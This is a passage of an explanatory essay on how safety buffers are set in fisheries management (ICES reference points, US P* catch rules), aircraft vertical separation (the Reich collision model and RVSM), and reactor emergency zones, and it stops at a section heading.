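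Scientists usually find Fpa by simulation. EQSIM, the program that ICES has used for most of its well-studied stocks, projects a stock forward at a fixed F while recruitment varies at random. Albertsen and colleagues describe 200-year simulations from which they kept the last 50 years. The risk is the share of simulated stocks below Blim, and Fpa is the F at which that share reaches 5%. The same program finds the F with the highest median catch. ICES uses the lower of the two rates as its target, FMSY.

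If a stock had a 5% risk of falling below Blim each year, and years were independent, it would have a 64% chance of falling below Blim at least once in 20 years. Years aren't independent, because a depleted stock tends to stay depleted, so a real stock would probably have fewer but longer episodes below Blim.

### The catch rule

ICES reduces its advised fishing rate when the stock falls below a trigger called MSY Btrigger. In principle this is the bottom of the range in which a stock would fluctuate if boats fished it at FMSY, with only a 5% chance of a lower value. Many stocks have not been fished that lightly for long enough to reveal the range, so ICES usually sets the trigger equal to Bpa. The rule is:

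- At or above the trigger, F = FMSY.
- Between Blim and the trigger, F = FMSY × (spawning biomass / trigger).
- If that would leave the stock below Blim, ICES advises whatever lower rate would bring it back above Blim by the end of the forecast year, or no catch at all if no rate would.

Suppose FMSY is 0.30 and the example stock has fallen to 120,000 tonnes. The rule gives an F of 0.26 if the trigger is 139,000 tonnes and 0.19 if it is 193,000 tonnes.

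| σ | Trigger, if Blim is 100,000 tonnes | F as the stock reaches Blim | Cut from FMSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118,000 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 139,000 | 0.22 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 164,000 | 0.18 | 39% |
| 0.4 | 193,000 | 0.16 | 48% |

When σ is small, the fleet is still fishing at nearly its full rate when the stock reaches the limit, and the advice may then drop to zero. Lordan and colleagues cite an earlier ICES workshop that criticised this because F changes sharply and the stock has little time to respond when the trigger is close to Blim. The buffer is meant to cover measurement error, but it also gives catch cuts time to work before the stock reaches the limit. More precise measurement shrinks the buffer but doesn't make the stock respond any faster.

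For a healthy stock, FMSY limits catches more than the buffer does. ICES estimated one blue ling stock at 98,695 tonnes in 2025, with a Blim of 54,000 tonnes and a trigger of 75,037. It advised a catch of 11,197 tonnes, which would leave 93,046 tonnes the next year. A catch of 29,207 tonnes would have brought the stock down to its trigger, and one of 50,413 tonnes would have brought it down to Blim.

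A stock below Blim can be fished with a lower probability of being above Blim later than ICES normally requires. An ICES (2024) guideline for fisheries that catch several stocks of the same species calls for zero catch if no fishing rate would give a stock more than a 50% chance of recovering above Blim in the year after the advice applies. A stock with a 55% chance could therefore still be fished, although ICES normally aims for a 95% chance of staying above Blim.

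Cutting the fishing rate does not always keep stocks above the limit. ICES (2025) reported that the number of stocks below Blim in the Celtic Seas had been increasing even though fishing mortality had fallen over the previous decade, because many stocks were producing fewer young. Governments also do not always follow the rule. Northeast Arctic cod was below Bpa in 2025, and Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) noted that the cod quota was higher than scientists had advised.

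For some short-lived species, most of the catch can be fish born the year before, so a gradual cut based on last year's adults would come too late. ICES instead sets an amount of fish that must remain in the sea after fishing, and the fleet may take the surplus, usually up to a maximum fishing rate.

### When the plot has no bend

For many stocks, the plot is a cloud of points with no visible bend. ICES guidelines sort stocks into six types by the shape of the cloud, and for some types scientists set the limit by convention. Lordan and colleagues report that scientists set Blim at the lowest spawning biomass on record for 32 of 79 stocks, and derived it from that biomass for another ten.

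The lowest recorded biomass is a practical limit because the stock has recovered from that level, but it depends more on how hard people have fished than on the stock's biology. The more a stock has been depleted, the more lenient its limit. Albertsen and colleagues wanted ICES to abandon the convention in nearly all cases, and Lordan and colleagues warn that it could encourage further depletion of a stock that is already low. Blue whiting's Blim is approximately its lowest recorded biomass, so although the buffer based on a σ of 0.246 is calculated precisely, the limit it is added to rests on convention. AI developers who set a threshold for catastrophic misuse are in a similar position, since all their observations come from models that have not caused a catastrophe.

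Even when scientists avoid this convention, the choice of method for setting Blim can matter more than any buffer. For herring west of Scotland, one method takes the lowest biomass that produced better than median recruitment, which gives a Blim of 46,600 tonnes. Requiring recruitment in the top fifth instead gives 107,000 tonnes. Fitting a hockey-stick curve gives 430,770 tonnes, close to the highest biomass recorded. The largest figure is more than nine times the smallest, while a buffer based on a σ of 0.4 less than doubles Blim.

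A single year can also determine the result, because some stocks depend on rare years with huge numbers of young. To illustrate this, Lordan and colleagues show two hockey-stick curves for western horse mackerel, one with the 1982 data point and one without it.

Other countries more often define the limit as a fraction of a larger biomass. Canada's default limit is 40% of BMSY, the average biomass of a stock fished at FMSY. New Zealand requires a rebuilding plan when a stock falls below half of BMSY or 20% of the unfished biomass, B0, whichever is higher. Albertsen and colleagues found that ICES values of Blim ranged from 1.3% to 38% of B0, and that half were below 10%. They proposed setting Blim at 10–25% of B0, depending on the species, wherever the plot has no clear bend.

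This is also a convention, and B0 is hard to estimate. Scientists have plausible figures for New Zealand stocks with a short history of fishing, but nobody knows how many cod an unfished North Sea would hold. Participants at the later workshop also compared 10% of B0 with Blim for stocks that had both, and found no relationship. Using a fraction of B0 does have one clear advantage, which is that overfishing a stock no longer lowers its limit.

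A related problem arises when a stock becomes less productive. ICES scientists have increasingly dropped older data for stocks such as North Sea cod and herring because they think conditions have changed. Lowering Blim is recalibration if warmer water has reduced the number of young that the sea can support, but it is erosion if the stock produces fewer young because people have caught too many adults. The recent data can look much the same in both cases. Lordan and colleagues recommend that scientists recalculate Blim from shortened data only if this does not increase the risk to the stock and they have a good understanding of what drives recruitment.

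### The American method

The United States puts its buffer on the catch instead of the stock. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit (OFL), the catch that would result from fishing the current stock at the highest permitted rate. Regional councils then use a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch (ABC), and may not set a quota above it. For stocks with good data, many use a method called P* ("P-star"):

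ABC = OFL × exp(σ × z)

P* is the tolerated chance that the ABC exceeds the true OFL, σ is the error in the logarithm of the estimated OFL, and z is the point below which a share P* of a standard normal distribution lies. P* must be under 50%, so z is negative and the ABC is smaller than the OFL. If σ is 0.36, a P* of 45% gives a z of −0.126 and an ABC of about 96% of the OFL, while a P* of 25% gives a z of −0.674 and an ABC of about 78% of the OFL.

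| P* | ABC as a share of OFL, σ = 0.36 | ABC as a share of OFL, σ = 0.72 | Harm of overfishing that would justify P*, as a multiple of the catch forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 96% | 91% | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 91% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 62% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 31% | 19 |

Scientists can estimate σ statistically, but P* is a policy choice. The councils write the rule for the ABC into their management plans, and their scientific committees apply it. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the tolerated chance, B/(B + H), to show what each choice of P* implies. A council that picks 0.45 is acting as if a year of overfishing were only 1.2 times as bad as losing the catch that caution would give up.

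That may be reasonable, because P* and the ICES 5% are probabilities of different events. A catch above the OFL in one year removes somewhat too many fish, and the council can correct it the next year. A stock below Blim may take many years to recover, if it recovers at all. Oddly, though, uncertainty hardly changes the permitted catch when P* is close to 0.5. Doubling σ from 0.36 to 0.72 lowers that catch by only about four percentage points when P* is 0.45, compared with 24 points when P* is 0.05.

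### Testing the whole system in simulation

All these formulas assume that the scientists' models are roughly right. Fisheries scientists use closed-loop simulation, which they call management strategy evaluation, to find out what happens when the models are wrong.

The method originated at the International Whaling Commission, whose scientists had argued for years about how many whales there were and how fast they bred. In the late 1980s several teams wrote competing catch rules, and the Commission's Scientific Committee tested them on simulated whale populations, including some with biased surveys or incomplete catch records. The Commission accepted the chosen rule in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial quotas, because its moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force.

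A closed-loop simulation starts with an invented stock whose true size the programmer knows. Each simulated year, the program produces survey and catch data with realistic errors, estimates the stock from those data, applies the catch rule and lets a simulated fleet take the quota. The catch changes the stock, which changes the next year's data. The program repeats this cycle over simulated decades, in hundreds of random histories. The programmer then changes the invented stock, for example by making its young less likely to survive, but does not adjust the catch rule to match. A good rule keeps the stock above its limit in most of these versions, even if another rule would produce more fish in the version scientists consider most likely.

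An open-loop simulation leaves out the data, the assessment and the delay. *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) explains why the delay matters. ICES typically uses data up to last year to give advice this year for catches next year. If a stock shrinks by 15% a year and the forecast misses the decline, two years of delay leave it 28% smaller than the estimate used for the advice. With σ at 0.2, that takes a stock measured at Bpa down to Blim, even if the measurement was perfect.

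Winker and colleagues compared EQSIM's fixed-rate projections with a closed-loop simulation for four stocks that ICES had recently reviewed. For three of them, fishing at the FMSY from EQSIM gave the stock more than a 5% chance of falling below Blim. For the fourth, the rate met the 5% rule but was too high to produce the largest catch. Their simulation added random error to the true biomass each year instead of rerunning the full stock assessment. This common shortcut saves a lot of computing but cannot capture every way an assessment goes wrong.

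### The dispute over the ICES rule

Albertsen and colleagues ran the broadest test of the ICES system, on 68 stocks. They simulated 60 years of fishing 250 times under each of six rules and judged the results by the last ten years. One rule used the official ICES values, and another used the true values, which no real manager would know. Some of the others replaced FMSY with a cruder rate, such as the one that would bring the stock to 40% of its unfished biomass. The simulated stocks followed a Beverton–Holt curve, in which recruitment levels off gradually, whereas most ICES values came from hockey-stick curves. This mismatch was deliberate, to test how each rule performed under a wrong assumption.

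The ICES rule had the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limits, even though the test assumed perfect estimates of stock size. Its FMSY was typically about 30% above the true value. The rule based on 40% of unfished biomass set its fishing rate about 40% too low, but it produced higher long-term catches with less risk.

The reason is that fishing too hard does more harm than fishing too lightly. Fishing too hard shrinks the stock, which then cannot support large catches until it has rebuilt, whereas most of the fish spared by lighter fishing can still be caught later. Albertsen and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which fishing at 75% of FMSY still gave about 95–99% of the maximum catch. Winker and colleagues found that even at around 60% of FMSY, the long-term loss was less than 5%. A large buffer on the fishing rate therefore reduces catches only slightly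 once the stock has grown, though fishers have to accept smaller catches first.

The test also exposed a weakness in the 5% rule. The rule had lowered FMSY for 92% of the herring, sardine and sprat stocks, and the ICES system protected these fairly well. It had lowered FMSY for only 30% of stocks in the cod group and 25% of flatfish stocks, and most stocks in these two groups ended up overfished in the simulations. Many had a Blim so far below their unfished size that even heavy fishing seldom took them there. Keeping the chance of falling below Blim to 5% gives a stock little protection when Blim is that low, for example at 3% of its unfished size.

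Lordan and colleagues reviewed these results at the follow-up workshop in 2022, where participants objected that using one type of recruitment curve for every stock ignored the judgement of the experts who choose a curve for each. About two-thirds of stocks would also need a Blim based on B0, which many participants did not trust. Some worried that scientists would be making decisions that belong to managers. The participants did not agree on a new framework and asked for more work on the simulations.

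The objection about the recruitment curve is partly valid, because two of the alternative rules used the same type of curve as the simulated stocks. But the shared curve cannot explain the whole result. A rule based on a hockey-stick curve, with Blim kept at or above 10% of B0, produced the highest long-term catches and the second-best record on risk. Another rule, which used no recruitment curve, also did well on most measures.

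Some participants thought the ICES system was too cautious. They argued that it ignores how fish grow more slowly, mature later and die more often when a stock becomes crowded. Lordan and colleagues report an analysis of 53 stocks in which including these effects raised FMSY to an average of 50% above the ICES values. Crowding matters mainly in large stocks, and scientists have few observations of those because fleets kept most stocks small for decades. There is still disagreement about whether the FMSY values are too high or too low, which is a reason to prefer a rule that works tolerably in either case.

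Silvar-Viladomiu, Batts and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical review of ICES reference points*, looked at how scientists had set the values for 79 stocks. They found that the system accounted for several sources of uncertainty and that scientists reviewed the values often, but they also found occasional departures from the guidelines and poor documentation. According to their summary for the first workshop, scientists had sometimes put stocks with similar data into different types, and a stock's type determines how scientists set its Blim. A change in Blim usually moved the trigger too, because the trigger is often a fixed multiple of Blim.

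A third meeting in 2024, ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points*, calculated values for more than 20 stocks. It recommended that Blim always be above the Allee threshold where scientists can estimate one, that the lowest recorded biomass no longer serve as Blim for stocks whose plots show no pattern, and that FMSY calculations include the delay between data and catches. It also found benefits in fishing below FMSY, with short-term losses of catch as the main drawback, but could not agree on how far below. The position of the trigger had little effect on the results.

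In 2025 Winker and colleagues were still urging ICES to phase out EQSIM, which it had used for more than three-quarters of its data-rich stocks. They also proposed treating FMSY as an upper limit on the fishing rate rather than a target, so that the advised rate would have its own buffer.

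## Aircraft separation: distances derived from a tolerated collision rate

Aviation planners know exactly where their limit lies, because two aircraft collide only when they touch, but they don't know exactly where each aircraft is. An altimeter can be wrong, an aircraft can drift off its route, and a pilot can climb to a height another aircraft is using. Planners allow for these errors by setting a separation minimum, the smallest distance air traffic controllers may allow between two aircraft. In the 1980s, they used a tolerated collision rate to decide whether one of these distances could safely be halved.

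Where controllers have radar, they typically keep aircraft either 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. Brooker (2002) explains in *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems* that one of the two is enough, so an airliner may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher.

### Early distances

The first minimum distances between aircraft on radar came from judgement. *Terminal Area Separation Standards* (Thompson, 1997) traces the American 3-mile minimum to an agreement between regulators and industry in 1949 or 1950, apparently a consensus among users of Washington's National Airport. A 5-mile minimum for aircraft more than 40 miles from the radar appeared in a 1953 manual, almost certainly because distant aircraft made wider marks on the screen. Thompson found no analysis behind either number. Staff at the US Federal Aviation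 Administration (FAA) had investigated in the early 1970s and concluded that "no rationale exists".

Tests could change a required distance quickly. In January 1970 regulators required aircraft to stay 10 miles behind the new Boeing 747, whose wings leave strong vortices in the air. By February, after tests, they had cut the distance to 5 miles.

The minimum vertical separation was 1,000 feet until 1960, when it rose to 2,000 feet for aircraft above about 29,000 feet. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure, which changes more slowly with height where the air is thin. A pressure error of one hectopascal therefore puts the reading off by about 27 feet at sea level but about 73 feet at 30,000 feet. The 29,000-foot threshold had less to do with measurement than with how high the aircraft of the time could fly, according to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum*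 (2012) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

### The Reich collision risk model

*An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems*, from the 1960s, adopted a tolerable accident rate of one in ten million. It concluded that planners could not yet safely reduce any separation over the ocean, but that with more data a vertical distance of 1,000 or even 500 feet might prove safe. Planners needed a model to derive a distance from an accident rate, and P. G. Reich of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment supplied one in 1966. He set it out in three parts in *Analysis of Long-Range Air Traffic Systems*.

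The model treats each aircraft as a box. Two boxes overlap in one dimension when their centres are less than one box apart in that dimension, and the aircraft collide when the boxes overlap in all three. In its general form, the model is

N = Px × Py × Pz × (u/2λx + v/2λy + w/2λz)

- N is the expected number of collisions per hour between the two aircraft.
- Px, Py and Pz are the probabilities that they overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at any given moment.
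- u, v and w are their average relative speeds in those three directions.
- λx, λy and λz (lambda) are the length, width and height of an aircraft.

The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) gives one version of the derivation, where RVSM stands for "reduced vertical separation minimum". To pass another aircraft, an aircraft must move 2λx relative to it, which takes 2λx/u hours. If the two overlap lengthwise for a share Px of the time, they must start to overlap Px × u/(2λx) times an hour. Each start is a collision if they already overlap sideways and vertically, which has probability Py × Pz. The same reasoning for the other two directions gives the other two terms.

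Two 67-metre airliners, each flying at 480 knots, overlap for about a quarter of a second when they meet head-on. Analysts almost never observe such a brief overlap, so they count how many aircraft come within a much larger distance of each other, such as 120 nautical miles, and scale the number down.

Amai and Nagaoka, in *Airspace Safety Assessment for Implementation of the Japanese Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation*, used the model before Japan changed its minimum in 2005. In the month with the most encounters, an average aircraft passed 0.89 others per flight hour on the same route at the next level, counted as the equivalent number of head-on passes. The chance of sideways overlap was 0.091, and they took Pz to be 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. A factor of 1.02 covers collisions that begin from the side or from above. The result is

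0.89 × 0.091 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ × 1.02 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour

This figure counts accidents, not collisions, because a collision destroys two aircraft and aviation statisticians count it as two fatal accidents.

Better navigation increases Py, the probability that two aircraft overlap laterally, because aircraft that follow the same line exactly are more likely to be directly above one another. Radar tracks from one Japanese route fitted a mixture of two curves. About 80% of the mixture had a standard deviation of only 0.13 nautical miles around the centre line, and the rest was spread much more widely. If every aircraft had kept to the line as well as the accurate group, Py would have risen from 0.091 to about 0.137, increasing the calculated risk on the route by half. Amai and Nagaoka suggest that pilots could fly slightly to one side of the line, if this did not add too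 much to their workload.

### The target level of safety

Planners compare the calculated rate with a target level of safety, the highest calculated accident rate allowed for a separation rule. They usually set this target by extending the past decline in accident rates into the future. American bridge engineers took the average safety of existing bridges as their target, whereas aviation planners require new rules to improve on past safety.

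Brooker gives ICAO's 1995 target for all mid-air collisions between aircraft cruising in controlled airspace as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. At a million flight hours a year, roughly the British figure at the time, that would mean one collision in about 130 years. Planners allot a third of this, 5 × 10⁻⁹, to collisions from loss of vertical separation. Mitici and Blom (2018), in *Mathematical Models for Air Traffic Conflict and Collision Probability Estimation*, add that a design must meet this target without counting on onboard collision-avoidance equipment, so the real risk should be lower.

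To turn the target collision rate into a distance, planners divide it by every term in the model except Pz, the probability of vertical overlap. The result is the highest Pz that meets the target. The vertical separation minimum must be large enough to keep the actual probability below that value.

### Halving the vertical distance

Fuel shortages in the 1970s made the 2,000-foot rule expensive. Jets burn the least fuel within a narrow band of altitudes, and the rule allowed only seven levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. A 1,000-foot minimum would provide thirteen. Earlier attempts to settle the question had failed mainly because nobody had a clear way to assess the risk, and ICAO's manual says that operational judgement alone could not justify the change.

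The available data on altimeters were poor. Gilsinn and Shier (1976), in *Mathematical Approaches To Evaluating Aircraft Vertical Separation Standards*, listed dozens of sources of error, from a dent in the aircraft's skin near the pressure sensor to friction in the instrument. Published estimates of the largest error in holding the displayed height ranged from 360 to 750 feet. Engineers usually combined the separate errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares and assumed the total followed a normal distribution. Gilsinn and Shier warned that several sources had reported more extreme errors than a normal distribution predicts.

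An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the error in each aircraft's height has a standard deviation of 50 feet, so the error in the height difference between two aircraft has a standard deviation of √(50² + 50²) = 70.7 feet. If the aircraft are 50 feet tall and should be 1,000 feet apart, they touch when the error reduces their separation by 950 feet. The table compares a normal distribution of errors with a double-exponential one, in which the chance of an error falls by the same proportion with every extra foot.

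| Error in one direction | Chance if errors are normal | Chance if errors are double-exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 8% | 7% |
| 200 feet | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 300 feet | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 950 feet | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The normal and double-exponential curves are hard to tell apart at 100 feet, where data are plentiful, but they differ by a factor of more than 10³² at 950 feet. To hold the chance of contact to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the aircraft would need to be about 440 feet apart under the normal curve and about 910 feet apart under the double-exponential one. The second distance leaves only about 90 feet of the 1,000-foot separation to spare, and the aircraft would need all of it if the standard deviation rose from 70.7 to 78 feet. The shape of the tail matters even more when an optimizer selects options with extreme errors.

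Reich handled the problem by calculating the risk under three assumptions about large errors, which gave a range instead of one figure. The most pessimistic assumption was that every large error would take an aircraft exactly to its neighbour's height. Another was that large errors were spread evenly over a range, and the third was that they became exponentially rarer with size.

To remedy the poor data, eight countries began using precision radars in studies from 1982 to measure how high aircraft were flying and compare this with their assigned levels. The measurement had to be independent of the aircraft's own altimeter, because when an altimeter is faulty, the pilot can see the assigned height on the display while flying at a different one, and the controller receives the same wrong figure.

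ICAO's *RVSM Task Force* (2002) describes how an expert panel then chose a target. The countries' proposals ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and the panel settled on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The target covered only technical risk, which is the risk from errors in keeping height when everyone intends the right level. In 1988 the panel concluded that aircraft could meet the target with 1,000 feet of vertical separation if regulators set an equipment standard, introduced new procedures and monitored the results.

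Under ICAO's manual, an aircraft fails to comply if its altimetry error reaches 245 feet or its total height error reaches 300 feet. Monitoring agencies check heights with ground stations and onboard satellite-positioning units. ICAO expects a new safety assessment at least once a year.

The change came first in the North Atlantic, on 27 March 1997. Planners there had studied past mistakes by pilots and controllers, and decided that a target for technical risk was not enough. They added a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for loss of vertical separation from any cause. This includes operational risk, such as an aircraft flying at the wrong level or a pilot missing an instruction.

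### Calculated risks in three regions

The table gives calculated risks in fatal accidents per billion flight hours. On this scale the technical target is 2.5 and the total target is 5.

| Airspace | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, before the change in 2005 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Africa and the Indian Ocean, assessed in 2007 before the change | below 2.5 | most of the total | about 15 |
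| Australia and neighbouring countries, 2023 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

The technical risks for Japan and Australia are not directly comparable. Amai and Nagaoka had no height measurements for the aircraft that would use the Japanese airspace, so they assumed the fleet would only just meet ICAO's specification. They expected the actual risk to be lower.

Africa's plan to introduce reduced vertical separation minima (RVSM) met the technical target for collision risk in two assessments but missed the total target both times. *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (Moek and Smeltink, 2005) concluded that the region needed significant measures to reduce vertical incidents. *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (Moek and Smeltink, 2007) found a large improvement, but the total risk was still three times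 the target. The region had planned to introduce RVSM in September 2006. It did so in September 2008, according to doc.surf's *reduced vertical separation minima*.

### Why operational errors dominate

Operational errors are rare, but they remove the whole buffer at once. In the Japanese calculation, the chance of vertical overlap is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ for aircraft at adjacent levels and 0.54 for aircraft at the same level. One minute at the wrong level therefore carries as much risk as 32 million minutes (about 60 years) of correct flying.

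Amai and Nagaoka based their estimate of operational risk on five deviations reported in a year with about 674,000 flight hours. Three were of 400 or 500 feet. In the other two, someone relayed the wrong flight level and the aircraft ended up 4,000 feet from the correct one. Those two errors lasted 130 seconds in total and produced more than 99% of the operational risk. One more two-minute error of that kind would have raised the total risk from 4.1 to about 6.5, well over the target.

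The Australian figures have the same pattern. In about 1.18 million flight hours in 2023, pilots and controllers reported 65 large height deviations, which lasted 48 minutes in total and accounted for 93% of the calculated risk. Almost half of the operational risk came from one 13-minute error, in which one control centre told the next to expect an aircraft at 31,000 feet when it was at 33,000.

The calculated total therefore depends on whether people report their mistakes. A region where staff report honestly can appear more dangerous than one where they keep quiet, and Moek and Smeltink thought that under-reporting had probably made the African estimates too low. The Australian agency tracks how many reports come from pilots and how many from controllers, and treats controllers' willingness to report their own errors as a good sign. Reports also help only if someone acts on them, and regulators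 failed to act on a long record of close calls before the 2025 midair collision in Washington.

Halving the distance also halved the time to catch some of these errors. An aircraft that climbs by mistake at 1,000 feet per minute now reaches the next level in one minute instead of two. Better measurement had the same side effect in fisheries.

Brooker found a similar pattern in British reports of close encounters from 2000. None resulted from inaccurate radar or normal altimeter error. Most involved failures of procedure or communication, such as a misunderstood instruction or a lapse of memory. Brooker says equipment errors put an aircraft in the "wrong place on right flight path", while human errors put it in the "right place on wrong flight path". Analysts designed the early collision models for equipment errors and had to adapt them to human errors.

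### Criticisms of the targets and models

Accident counts cannot confirm that an airspace meets its target. Brooker explains that if no collision occurs in a period, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the expected number was below three. To show in this way that a region meets the target of 5 × 10⁻⁹, they would need about 1.2 billion flight hours without a vertical collision, or about 1,000 years of traffic at the Australian rate. Brooker concludes that such risk estimates are assertions, which planners must defend by argument.

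The Reich model also leaves out how a situation develops. Mitici and Blom point out that it treats position and speed as independent and assumes that conditions don't change over time. But an aircraft that has left its level is often climbing or descending, and the pilot or controller may be about to notice. Analysts can adjust the model, as the Australian agency does by using a vertical speed of 1,000 feet per minute for aircraft that cross levels without permission. Newer simulations can follow aircraft, crews and controllers from moment to moment.

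A more realistic model isn't always more useful, though. Brooker warns against models so elaborate that nobody can estimate their inputs, especially the probabilities of human error. Pessimistic guesses don't help, because several of them together usually make even a safe system appear to fail. Brooker prefers to divide the risk into independent parts, each of which reduces it by a factor of 100 or 1,000 and is common enough to measure. The Reich model largely works this way. Japan could estimate sideways overlap from 17,610 radar observations and passing rates from a year of flight plans, although it had never observed a collision from these causes. The method's weakness is that multiplying the parts together is valid only if they are independent.

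The targets are worth keeping for a similar reason. Planners can use them to find where an airspace's risk lies, though not to prove that the airspace is safe. Before African planners changed the separation minimum, they learned that altimeters were good enough but that coordination and incident reporting were not.

Brooker also defends fixed minima against proposals to let pilots or computers judge each encounter separately. A controller with a fixed minimum does not have to estimate the chance of a collision for every pair of aircraft, which removes one opportunity for error. Aircraft that would otherwise have passed close together stay near or beyond the minimum, so most mistakes begin while the aircraft are a safe distance apart.

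Fixed separation distances can stay in use after the reasons for them have been lost. Brooker (2007) complained in *Air traffic management innovation* that European safety regulation was making new methods harder to introduce, and Brooker (2011) asked in *Air Traffic Control Separation Minima* why the critical minima had hardly changed for decades. Zhao argued in a 2008 conference paper that aviation still lacked a systematic and transparent way to set separation minima. The 3-mile and 5-mile radar distances are hard to recalibrate because nobody recorded what they were meant to cover. Even so, American regulators in the late 1980s allowed 2.5 miles between some aircraft on final approach, and Thompson notes that a specific analysis supported the change.

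### The evidence for a smaller buffer

The vertical buffer shrank by recalibration, not erosion. Airlines wanted the change because it saved fuel, but the case for it rested on evidence about the errors that the buffer had to cover:

- Eight countries measured the heights of real aircraft independently of the aircraft's own altimeters.
- Analysts used a published model to convert those errors into an accident rate, and compared it with a stated target.
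- Altimeters and autopilots had become more accurate, and regulators required every aircraft using the smaller distance to meet a common standard.
- Monitoring agencies went on measuring heights and recalculating the risk after the change, so they could detect a fleet that was getting worse.

This evidence was strongest for technical risk. For operational risk, ICAO's first guidance only required regional planners to make sure that errors and emergencies did not become more dangerous with 1,000 feet of separation. The North Atlantic planners partly addressed this by setting a target for total risk, but the estimates compared with it still depend on a few minutes of reported mistakes a year.

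## Exclusion zones around reactors and rocket launches

An exclusion zone protects people from an accident without making the accident less likely. Planners assume that a reactor has leaked or a rocket has broken up, estimate how far the harm would reach, and draw a boundary around that area. Unlike the buffers for beams, fish stocks and aircraft, which keep operators short of a limit, an exclusion zone protects bystanders after an operator has passed one.

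American regulators recently accepted that the emergency zone around some small reactors could shrink from ten miles to the site fence, while they nearly doubled the length of the no-fly area for SpaceX's Starship rocket.

### From an assumed leak to a boundary

The US siting rule dates from 1962. Under its current text (eCFR, *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*), an applicant first assumes that radioactive material has escaped from the reactor core. The assumed accident has generally involved a substantial meltdown, according to a footnote in FindLaw's copy. The applicant then calculates doses at different distances, using the local weather and the leak rate of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

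*Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (NUREG-0396; Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978) lists the assumptions regulators used for the worst case. All of the core's noble gases and half of its radioactive iodine escape into the containment, which holds but leaks at a specified rate. Safety equipment that should reduce the leak works badly or not at all. The weather disperses the plume so poorly that doses would be lower at least 95% of the time. The buffer comes from combining these pessimistic assumptions rather than from a single margin of kσ.

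| Zone | What fixes its outer edge | What applies inside |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion area | 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours | The operator controls all activity, normally by owning the land |
| Low population zone | The same doses over the whole passage of the cloud | People may live there if authorities could probably protect or evacuate them |
| Emergency planning zone for the plume | About 10 miles | Authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people |
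| Emergency planning zone for food | About 50 miles | Authorities prepare to protect milk, crops and water |

The rem is a unit of radiation dose. Early illness starts at about 50 rem and serious early injury at about 200. The 25 rem in the rule matched a once-in-a-lifetime accidental dose for radiation workers. Regulators offered it as a reference value for comparing sites, not as an acceptable dose for the public.

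In poor weather, the dose falls roughly with distance to the power of 1.5. The median exclusion radius in 1978 was about half a mile, so if the dose there is 25 rem, the dose r miles away is

25 × (0.5/r)^1.5

This gives doses of 8.8 rem at one mile, 1 rem at 4.3 miles and 0.28 rem at ten miles. If the assumed release were ten times larger, the exclusion radius would grow by a factor of 10^(2/3), to about 2.3 miles. The size of the zone therefore depends heavily on the release the applicant assumes, and the siting calculation assumes that the containment stays intact.

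### Why ten miles

In 1976 state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for. The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a task force, which replied in NUREG-0396 that no single accident was an adequate basis for planning. The task force considered deriving a distance from risk, but that might have required it to decide how much risk was acceptable, which it saw as outside its job. It instead looked at the consequences of a range of accidents, taking some account of their probability.

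The trigger for action was a set of EPA guide doses, at which authorities should protect people by measures such as sheltering or evacuation. For the whole body they ran from 1 to 5 rem. Collins and colleagues gave three main reasons for planning out to ten miles:

- In the worst accident that plants were designed to withstand, no site they analysed would exceed the upper guide doses beyond ten miles, and over 70% of plants would not exceed the lower ones.
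- Meltdowns in which the core melted down through the containment would generally stay below the guide doses beyond that distance.
- In the worst meltdowns, where the containment fails and releases material straight into the air, prompt action within ten miles would prevent many early injuries and deaths.

People beyond ten miles could still receive a dose above the guide levels that called for action. If a core melted, the chance of exceeding those levels was about 70% at two miles, 40% at five and 30% at ten. The task force put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a large uncertainty, so the chance of exceeding the guide levels at ten miles was about 1 in 67,000 per reactor-year. Going from five miles to ten reduces the risk by only a quarter, so these figures alone do not explain the choice of ten miles. But the chance of doses large enough to injure people quickly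 dropped substantially at about ten miles. Authorities would have to improvise any protective action needed farther out.

The task force recommended a 50-mile food zone because it expected regulators to lower the guide dose for an infant's thyroid from 10 rem to about 1.5. This dose mattered because cows concentrate radioactive iodine in their milk. Under the 10 rem guide, the task force would have recommended 25 miles.

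The NRC extended the comment period on the report to hear reactions to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and in 1980 it required both distances for large reactors. It allowed zones for gas-cooled and very small reactors to be set case by case. Three early plants had five-mile zones.

### The case for stopping at the fence

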